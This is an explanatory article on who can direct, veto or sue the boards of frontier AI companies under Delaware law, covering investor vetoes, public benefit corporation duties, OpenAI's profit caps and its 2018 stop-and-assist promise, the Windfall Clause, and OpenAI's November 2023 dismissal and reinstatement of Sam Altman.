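# Who can direct, veto or sue the boards of frontier AI companies: investor agreements, profit caps and mission trusts

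## What a board can decide, and who can direct, veto or sue

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind. Each is legally a corporation or part of one, and a corporation acts through its board of directors, which holds legal authority over the company and appoints its chief executive. Boards share that power with others to very different degrees. Investors negotiate vetoes before they invest, and founders often keep shares with extra votes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation both have a public mission and choose directors at their respective companies.

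For most decisions this hardly matters, because nearly everyone involved wants the company to grow. It would matter if a board decided to take drastic action to harm or help a competitor, perhaps because the directors believed someone was about to build a dangerous system.

An outsider can hold four different powers over a decision like that, and the word "control" tends to obscure the differences between them. The power to order lets an outsider make the company act, while the power to block only lets them stop it from acting. The power to replace directors lets them change who makes the next decision, and so perhaps whether the last one stands. The power to sue lets them ask a judge to undo the act or award damages, usually months later. An investor can have one of these powers without the other three.

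### The board's authority

The rules come mainly from Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI Group are incorporated. An American company's internal affairs follow the law of the state that incorporated it, wherever its offices are. Section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, puts the company's business under the board's management or direction unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's highest internal legal document. *The Delaware Way*, a public guide from the State of Delaware, describes the board's authority as the statute's central mandate.

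Stockholders therefore own the company but do not run it. A few large steps need their vote, including a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets and a dissolution. Even then, they ordinarily vote on a proposal the board has already approved. They cannot draft a merger agreement themselves and impose it.

A board can also act quickly and with few directors. Under the default rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of five, three directors can hold a valid meeting by telephone and two of them can carry the vote, unless the charter or the bylaws (company rules that rank below the charter) require more.

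A power to give the board orders has to be granted in writing. Section 141 lets a charter give some of the board's powers to another person or body, though companies with outside investors seldom go that far. Investors usually get a say in who the directors are, which is a weaker power. Every director, including an investor's nominee, owes fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. If the investor gives an instruction, the nominee has to consider whether it would be good for the company, and a nominee who simply obeys may be in breach. The investor's leverage comes from picking a nominee who is likely to agree and replacing one who doesn't.

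### Electing and removing directors

A company can issue more than one class of shares, each with its own voting and economic rights, if its charter sets those rights out, as section 102 of the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter requires. One class may carry ten votes a share and another none. A charter may also reserve board seats for one class and give the directors in those seats more than one vote each. These rights need not depend on how much the shareholder invested. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a special class with a very small financial claim that lets trustees elect directors. In the original 2023 design, the class also entitled trustees to advance notice of certain board actions, but not to a veto.

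The power to remove directors follows the power to elect them. By default, section 141(k) lets holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, with or without cause. If the board has staggered terms, however, stockholders can remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. And if a class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. For example, if a small special class elects three of five directors, other investors who own 99% of the company's economic value cannot remove those three without cause, even if they strongly oppose a decision the three made.

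How quickly a majority of stockholders can replace directors depends on the company's charter. Some charters let them do it within a day by signing a written consent, while others make them wait for a meeting, and by then the board may have carried out its decision.

Investors can also gain powers by contract. American venture investors mostly start from the National Venture Capital Association's *Model Legal Documents*, a set of standard forms that includes a charter, an investors' rights agreement and a voting agreement. The charter creates the preferred stock that investors receive, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its guide to the forms. An investors' rights agreement typically gives larger holders financial information and a chance to buy into later rounds. It may also let an investor send a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. An observer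 cannot block anything, but early warning makes the investor's other powers more useful. In a voting agreement, stockholders promise each other to vote for certain nominees, such as one named by the lead investor. That promise covers only how they vote their shares, not what the nominee does once on the board.

### Investor vetoes

An investor veto is a right, in a charter or a contract, that bars the company from a listed act without the investor's consent. Lawyers call it a protective provision. An invented one might read:

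> As long as Example Ventures holds at least 5% of the Company's shares, the Company shall not, without Example Ventures' written consent, (a) merge with another company or sell substantially all of its assets; (b) issue shares that rank ahead of the Series B shares; or (c) grant a competitor an exclusive licence to any model that cost more than $100 million to train.

If the board wants to merge with a rival, Example Ventures can block the merger by refusing to sign. But it could only object to a board vote to stop all training and lend researchers to the same rival, because nothing on the list covers that. It also could not use the clause to force a merger that the board did not want.

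A 2026 Delaware case describes the consent rights obtained by two funds that rescued MPower, a company that lends to international students. The funds' consent was required for new stock, new debt, mergers and recapitalisations, changes to the corporate documents, the size of the board, the hiring and firing of managers, and bankruptcy. These rights are fairly strong, and they mostly protect the funds' money and their priority in getting paid. They don't cover day-to-day decisions about what the company makes, whom it sells to and what it stops doing. An investor in an AI company who wanted a veto over a halt in research would have to ask for one specifically.

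An investor's remedy for a breached veto depends on whether the veto is in the company's charter or in a separate contract. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, a guide for start-up founders, an act that breaches a charter veto is void from the beginning. If the veto is in a separate contract, the investor has contract remedies, which may include an injunction or may be limited to money.

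Until recently, it was unclear how much of a board's authority a company could give up by contract. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, struck down several rights that the investment bank Moelis & Company had granted to its founder, ruling that section 141(a) left those matters to the board. The legislature responded the same year with section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, which lets a company agree with a current or future stockholder not to do something, or to do it only with someone's consent. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision in January 2026. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the court held the plaintiff had sued too late, nine years after the agreement, and did not decide whether the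 founder's rights had been proper under the old law.

The new section answers most of the question for a veto that an AI company grants today. It also lets a company promise a stockholder that the company or its board will take a stated action, which is about as close as a contract can come to giving the stockholder a power to order. But the contract cannot do what the company's own charter forbids, or what Delaware law would not allow a charter to do.

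### How judges treat a board's decision

A stockholder who has no veto and too few votes can still sue. Under the business judgment rule, however, the judge presumes that the directors acted in good faith, with adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and does not ask whether their decision was wise. Carelessness counts against them only if it amounts to gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness.

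Judges examine board decisions more closely in two situations. When a board sells control of the company, they may ask whether its conduct was reasonable. When the decision-makers have a conflict of interest, they may ask whether the whole deal was fair. A 2025 Delaware statute narrowed the fairness test by protecting many deals between a company and its controlling stockholder if a committee of disinterested directors approves them in good faith, or if disinterested stockholders approve them. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute in February 2026, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

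What directors must aim for depends on the type of company. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek its long-run value for stockholders, and may benefit workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. Under sections 362 and 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits that the charter names. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs.

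In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to illustrate how the duties of a conventional company's board differ from those of a public benefit corporation's (PBC's) board. He argued that Elon Musk's price was so high that Twitter's directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have considered the effect on the forum as well as the price.

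Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but no court there ruled on the duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026, in a case about a company called MPower. MPower needed cash urgently, and two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered a rescue that would raise their share to nearly 85%. The board sent the offer to a committee of three independent directors with their own lawyers and bankers. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and ask for a stockholder vote. The committee approved the deal without one, and some of the diluted holders sued.

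Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, dismissed the case. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get the best price. Cook held that PBC directors do not have this single aim, because the statute requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests with other interests. He then applied the safe harbour in section 365(b), which treats a PBC director's balancing decision as proper if it was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." He read the quoted phrase as the old test for corporate waste, which a decision fails only if the company got nothing at all for what it gave. The plaintiffs had complained only of a poor search for better offers, which concerns the stockholders' financial interests. Cook reasoned that the plaintiffs would have had to address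 the other interests too to show that the directors were uninformed.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues at Wilson Sonsini conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested and informed PBC board with a rational purpose should have significant protection. Lawyers at their firm helped Anthropic design its trust, but their reading looks fair. The case was an easy one, though, because the plaintiffs conceded that the committee was independent and that they had no evidence of gross negligence, and the company got money it badly needed. Cook left open whether stricter review might apply to other sales of control. A board that gave its best model to a competitor for free would be far more exposed to a claim of waste, and no Delaware judge has decided whether a benefit to humanity counts as getting something in return.

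### Who can sue

The public cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

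Those figures are current. The 2026 amendments, which became law in June as the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), change only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

In a private PBC worth $500 billion, bringing this claim requires 2% of the stock, worth about $10 billion, which only a handful of investors could reach. Once the company lists its shares, $2 million of stock is enough, or 0.0004% of the total. A listing therefore extends the right to sue from a few large backers to thousands of holders, some of whom may care more about the mission than the share price. Their claims would still be hard to win, because the safe harbour protects directors however they balanced the competing interests.

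Most suits over a drastic decision would be derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. If a board gives away a valuable model, for example, stockholders lose money only because the company does, so the claim belongs to the company and any damages go to it. In a direct suit, the stockholder sues over a separate harm, such as being denied a vote that the charter guarantees. The board ordinarily manages the company's legal claims, so a derivative plaintiff must first ask the directors to sue, or show that asking would be pointless because too many of them are compromised. Usually, the plaintiff must also have owned shares at the time of the decision and must keep them until the case ends.

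A plaintiff who proves a breach of duty may still recover no damages. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter waive directors' liability for money damages when they breach the duty of care, and such waivers are common. The waiver cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. It can also cover officers such as the chief executive, but not against claims by the company or on its behalf. For PBC directors with no conflict of interest, section 365(c) adds that a failure to meet the balancing requirement is neither bad faith nor disloyalty for this purpose, unless the charter says otherwise. A waiver does not prevent an injunction, so a stockholder has better prospects if they learn of a plan in time to seek one.

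The weakness of this power is that a ruling can come long after the board acts. The MPower board approved its deal on March 28, 2025. The stockholders sued in August, the court refused to speed up the case, and it ruled sixteen months after the approval.

### The bar on knowing illegality

Courts do not defer to a board's decision to knowingly break the law. Directors have a personal duty not to have the company do this, even if they are sure that the company would profit. The courts derived this duty from Section 101(b), which lets people form a Delaware corporation only for lawful business or purposes.

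Massey Energy is a leading case. In 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The company had already pleaded guilty to criminal safety charges, and stockholders brought derivative suits alleging that the directors had let managers keep putting coal production ahead of safety law. When a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources, agreed to buy Massey, the stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop the sale. The court refused in 2011, but it found that the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, because a director who knowingly causes a company to seek profit by unlawful means is disloyal to it. It also warned that proving what each director knew would be hard.

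In 2017 the court dismissed the stockholders' derivative claims because they had lost standing, the legal right to bring those claims, when the sale closed (Potter Anderson, *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig*, 2017). The claims had passed to the buyer with everything else Massey owned. The rule against knowing illegality is firm, but an ordinary merger can end stockholders' right to sue over a violation.

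The better reading is that the safe harbour does not protect PBC directors who approve a crime against a competitor, even if they sincerely believe the crime would serve the company's mission by protecting humanity. Read in isolation, the safe harbour might seem to cover them, since their decision could be both informed and disinterested. But section 361 keeps PBCs under the rest of the corporation statute except where the PBC rules differ, and nothing in those rules widens "lawful business". No Delaware court has had to decide the point.

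### The four test decisions

**Halt and assist a rival.** The board stops developing its most advanced models and gives a competitor staff, computing power, research or the models themselves. This is lawful in itself, because Section 122 allows a company to donate for the public welfare or for scientific purposes, and to enter arrangements with others, even ones that share control. The halt raises antitrust questions if it is part of a bargain, because an agreement between competitors that one of them will stop competing can violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, whatever its motive. Directors of an ordinary corporation would have to explain how stockholders gain in the long run. PBC directors could point to the public benefit in the charter, and would be safest if the company received something in exchange. Standard vetoes seldom cover a halt, so the most likely threat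 to the decision is that stockholders replace the board with directors who reverse it.

**Buy or merge with a rival.** This too is lawful unless the deal may substantially lessen competition, in which case American antitrust agencies can sue to block it. Large deals require advance notice to those agencies, and foreign regulators may also review them. Outsiders have more power over these deals than over a halt. Most veto lists include mergers, and a company that merges into another normally needs its stockholders' approval, though one that buys a rival for cash may need only its board's vote. Delaware also forbids a nonprofit corporation without stock to merge directly with a PBC. A merger can end derivative suits over what the acquired company's directors did before it, as the Massey stockholders found.

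A company might **cut rivals off from models, chips or customers** by refusing to sell them access to its models or by signing exclusive contracts with chip suppliers or customers. Businesses may generally choose whom they deal with, so a refusal by one firm is usually lawful if it breaks no contract. Antitrust law becomes a serious obstacle when the company has monopoly power and uses these tactics to keep it, or when several firms agree on a boycott. Stockholders have little reason to object, since the policy may well make money, and a judge would see it as an ordinary commercial choice protected by the business judgment rule. The most likely plaintiffs are rivals and the antitrust agencies, which don't need to own shares to sue.

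**Disrupting a rival unlawfully** means deliberately interfering with it in ways the criminal law forbids, such as breaking into its computer systems, damaging its property or stealing its trade secrets. Neither a board vote nor an investor's consent can make this lawful, and a liability waiver does not cover directors who knowingly approve it. A stockholder who found out beforehand could ask a court for an injunction. Section 124 also allows the state's Attorney General to seek an injunction against unauthorised business, or to ask for the company's dissolution. Prosecutors and the injured rival have remedies outside company law. Investor vetoes are of little use, because investors do not negotiate vetoes over crimes. A few executives could also act without telling the board, and the directors, trustees and investors who might have objected would probably learn of it only after the damage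 was done.

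## OpenAI's profit caps and its promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI promised that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing with a rival and help it instead. A year later it began raising money from investors and had them sign papers accepting that its principles might cost them their whole stake. These two steps gave OpenAI's board more legal freedom to help a rival, or merge with one, than almost any other start-up's board has, but did much less to make the board use that freedom.

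### The 2019 structure

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so it had no shares to sell to investors. By 2019 it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and it created a limited partnership called OpenAI LP to raise the money. Investors and employees became limited partners, who share in the profits but do not run the business. The nonprofit ran the partnership as general partner, so its directors could order the for-profit arm to act without having to persuade a second board.

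OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. A profit cap limits an investor's total return, and at OpenAI everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later ones to be lower. Microsoft, which invested that summer, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cap as "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

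OpenAI put a large purple box at the start of the operating agreement, warning investors that the duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. It added that the company might never make a profit and that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

A warning like this can have legal force in a partnership. Delaware lets a partnership agreement reduce or remove managers' fiduciary duties to investors, which goes well beyond what a corporation's charter can do. An investor who had signed would have struggled to sue over a research halt that wiped out their stake, unless the board had acted in bad faith.

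The rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A proposal to hand research to a competitor would surely have been such a case.

OpenAI has not published the full order in which it would have paid everyone. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a thinly sourced company profile, lists early investors and employees first, up to their caps, then Microsoft, then the nonprofit, which would receive the surplus.

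### A worked payout

An investor who put in $10 million under a 100-times cap could receive at most $1 billion in total, as TechCrunch calculated when OpenAI announced the structure. Suppose that investment bought a right to 1% of everything the company pays out, ignoring dilution and the order of payment.

| Total the company pays out | 1% share before the cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
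|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap has no effect until total payouts pass $100 billion. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compares a 100-fold return to what people can make by investing early in a start-up, so a cap that high would leave most successful investments untouched. Under a far tighter nine-times cap, the same investor would keep $90 million whether the investment returned $200 million or $5 billion, and the nonprofit would receive the remaining $110 million or $4.91 billion.

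### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter in April 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that the commitment might apply if the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

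The promise to stop competing is firm, but its conditions are loose. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and the OpenAI Charter contains no test for that. The two-year trigger is only an example, and it depends on a forecast that well-informed people could dispute. The rival also has to be ahead, so a board that thought OpenAI was level or slightly in front could conclude that the promise did not apply.

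The clause does not cover a more worrying case, a rival that is close to AGI and careless. OpenAI did not promise to help such a rival or to slow down, and nothing in the OpenAI Charter authorises the company to disrupt one.

Signing an agreement with the rival would also create an antitrust risk that OpenAI could mostly avoid by stopping on its own. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. If public statements can attract a lawsuit, a signed agreement to stop and assist probably would too, though the suit might not succeed.

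### Who could invoke it, and who could enforce it

Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board could have invoked the clause by a vote of the directors without financial stakes. Investors would have had little ground for complaint, since OpenAI had announced in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received nothing. No board is known to have invoked the clause. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, the directors approached Anthropic about a merger, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, but there is no public sign that they relied on the clause.

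Forcing an unwilling board to keep the promise would have been much harder. Rivals had no contract with OpenAI. Members of the public had no standing to sue, even though OpenAI wrote in the OpenAI Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Investors had agreed to put the Charter first, but those agreements mainly protected OpenAI from investors who wanted profits, and few investors would sue to make their own company stop earning money.

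That left the state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An attorney general could have argued that directors who ignored an obvious trigger had betrayed the mission. The directors could have replied that the nonprofit's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that they honestly believed OpenAI would do this better than its rival. A judge would probably have deferred to them.

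### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI's promise to stop competing, made in the OpenAI Charter, formally still stands. When OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as OpenAI Group in October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice secured a commitment that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use. Disputes over the memorandum go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end it alone.

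California therefore has a contract to enforce, but it is weak on this point because OpenAI's clearest duty is only to publish the promise. The memorandum also identifies the OpenAI Charter by its web address without reproducing the text, so OpenAI might argue that it can edit the page. OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a new mission for OpenAI Group, but edits to the Charter are not on the list.

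Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, discussed the deal on *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025. He was pleasantly surprised that the attorneys general had mentioned the OpenAI Charter at all, but wished some of it were in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which would have given stockholders a firmer basis for a suit. The episode's summary describes the commitment to stop and assist as still binding, which seems too strong.

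OpenAI now emphasises five other principles, which Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* in April 2026. The document doesn't promise to stop competing. The closest it comes is saying that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI kept the OpenAI Charter on its website, including the promise to stop competing, after the new principles appeared, so Euronews (2026) went beyond the evidence when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But in a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as guiding its work. A board that wanted to stop competing could still cite the Charter's promise, though the promise seems unlikely to persuade a reluctant board.

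Company leaders still discuss combining their efforts. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had considered for developing AI safely. A Chinese account of the same remarks, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), lists a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as one option. In another, a single company gets ahead and melts everyone else's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The merger would be a much larger version of what OpenAI contemplated in 2018, and would need antitrust approval. Melting other companies' chips, if meant literally, would be unlawful, and no board could authorise it.

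### Whether a cap weakens the motive to beat rivals

OpenAI has presented the cap as a safety measure as well as a way to share wealth. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says that limiting shareholders' returns gives the company less incentive "to capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

This is right for an investor close to the cap. Suppose an investor's return is capped at 100 times the investment and is on course to reach exactly that. The company could rush out a model to defeat a rival, with equal chances of returning 500 times the investment or nothing. Without a cap, the gamble would return 250 times the investment on average, and an investor who cares only about the average would take it. With the cap, it would return only 50 times on average, so the same investor should oppose it.

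The argument fails for an investor far below the cap. Suppose the stake is on course to return five times the investment, and a gamble offers one chance in ten of a 100-fold return. The gamble is worth ten times the investment on average, with or without the cap, so the investor still wants to take it. First-round investors were in roughly this position in 2019, and the cap probably did little to restrain them for years. Single-digit caps would have started to restrain investors sooner.

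Gains above the cap go to the nonprofit. Its directors cannot keep the money for themselves, but they may still want it for the mission, and directors who expect to spend a fortune on humanity's behalf could persuade themselves that humanity needs them to win. The cap does not guard against this, but the OpenAI Charter partly does. OpenAI wrote there that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI, so the directors could accept a rival's success without abandoning their purpose.

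Caps also affect how much investors would lose if the company halted. Those who had already received the maximum would lose nothing, while the rest would lose whatever they would still have received. Lower caps therefore reduce the pressure on a board considering a halt. But OpenAI was still losing money when it abolished the caps, so a halt before then would have been expensive for nearly all its investors.

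### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another way to share extreme profits. An AI company would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In the paper's illustrative schedule, the company donates nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

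Under the Windfall Clause, a company that made $2 trillion in profit in a year, in a world economy of $100 trillion, would give away $209 billion. Its shareholders would keep about 90% of the profit and at least half of every additional dollar, so the motive to defeat rivals would remain largely intact, even at profits no company has ever made. OpenAI's cap was stricter, because an investor who reached it gained nothing more. The Windfall Clause also doesn't change who controls the company, whereas OpenAI combined its caps with a nonprofit that could give the company orders.

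An ordinary company could adopt the Windfall Clause more easily than OpenAI's profit caps, because the clause costs shareholders nothing unless the company becomes extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI's caps became a problem for investors much earlier.

### How the caps ended

OpenAI reportedly loosened the caps before it removed them. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise them by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-times cap would double in about four years and exceed 600 times the investment within ten.

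Investors wanted more than capped returns. If OpenAI was worth about $3 billion in 2019, a first-round stake had grown 100-fold on paper, before dilution, by the time the company's valuation reached $300 billion in 2025. New investors wanted ordinary shares. The Japanese group SoftBank agreed in spring 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Because OpenAI needed the money, SoftBank could exert this pressure without needing a veto or a board seat.

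OpenAI gave two main reasons for the change. In December 2024 it argued that investors supplying capital on this scale needed conventional equity. In May 2025 Altman told employees that capped profits had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did with many great AGI companies. The second reason has some merit, since competition should hold down any one company's profits. But if investors had expected competition to keep their returns below the caps, they would have had little reason to insist on removing them.

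Opponents of the restructuring petitioned California's Attorney General to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter that it was meeting its legal obligations and that many of the petition's legal arguments failed when the facts were fairly stated. The reorganisation went ahead that October, subject to the attorneys general's conditions. Investors received ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all returns above the caps in exchange for about 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

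Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps would have let investors and employees receive $500 billion in total before the nonprofit got anything. If the company paid out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, and a 26% stake would bring it $78 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the caps would have given the nonprofit $4.5 trillion, and the stake would bring it $1.3 trillion plus whatever the warrant added. The nonprofit would receive the same amount from the caps or the stake if the total payout were about $676 billion. It gave up much of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely successful, the outcome the caps were designed for, in return for a share of the payout if OpenAI's success is more modest.

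Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures. In 80,000 Hours' interview, Whitmer said it was unclear how the caps had changed over the years, and that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring. He thought the new package might come close to the original caps, or the warrant might be "a total fig leaf". He was somewhat reassured by the advisers involved. To analyse the deal, Delaware's Attorney General had hired Moelis & Company, the investment bank whose founder's vetoes had been challenged in the Delaware courts.

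Removing the profit caps makes investors more likely to oppose a board that is considering a halt. Under the caps, an investor who had received the maximum would have had no financial reason to object, but a halt could always reduce the value of a stockholder's shares in OpenAI Group.

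## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, two years before OpenAI abolished its profit caps, four directors of its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Dismissing a chief executive is one of the strongest powers a board has, and no investor had a legal right to stop them. By the following Tuesday night, the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

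No other frontier AI company's board has tested its independence this severely. But the directors were only replacing the chief executive, a far milder step than halting research or helping a competitor.

### The directors and their votes

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the independent directors held equity, as OpenAI (2023) pointed out when it announced the dismissal. The nonprofit had no stockholders, so nobody outside the board could vote a director in or out.

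The three independent directors held only half of the board's six votes, so they needed Sutskever's vote for a majority. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of his sworn testimony from October 2025. He said removal became feasible only after several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam." He testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft and lost in May 2026.

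The three independent directors asked Sutskever to write a memo, and he produced 52 pages accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if Altman learned of them. Many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with several of the other people involved.

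The board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Altman and Brockman also lost their board seats, though the directors wanted Brockman to stay on as an employee. They made Murati interim chief executive. Their only public reason for the dismissal was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board."

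### From Friday to Tuesday

Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that letting that happen would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were such circumstances.

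Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had received no warning. By Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing papers for a new company that could employ Altman's team, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

Murati, whom the directors had put in charge, campaigned for Altman's return, so on Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the week. Late on Sunday night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

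On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow both men unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal. At the trial he said he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the move "a Hail Mary."

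The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive, though without his board seat at first. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board.

Nobody had overruled the directors in any legal sense. They voted to reverse their own decision and to appoint their successors.

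### What forced the reversal

OpenAI's investors had no board seat and no veto over the choice of chief executive. Microsoft's contracts gave it a say in some "major decisions" about selling OpenAI's technology, but not in who ran the company. Reuters reported on the Monday after the dismissal that some investors were studying whether they could sue. Their case would have been weak because they had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns, and no court could have decided it within the week.

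The employees had no formal power either, but they could leave. A threat of mass resignation is usually hard to carry out because each signatory has to worry about finding work and whether the others will really go. Microsoft removed both worries by offering a job to everyone at OpenAI. According to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026), Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered to spend up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. Microsoft also owned the computers OpenAI used and had licences to OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed work fairly quickly.

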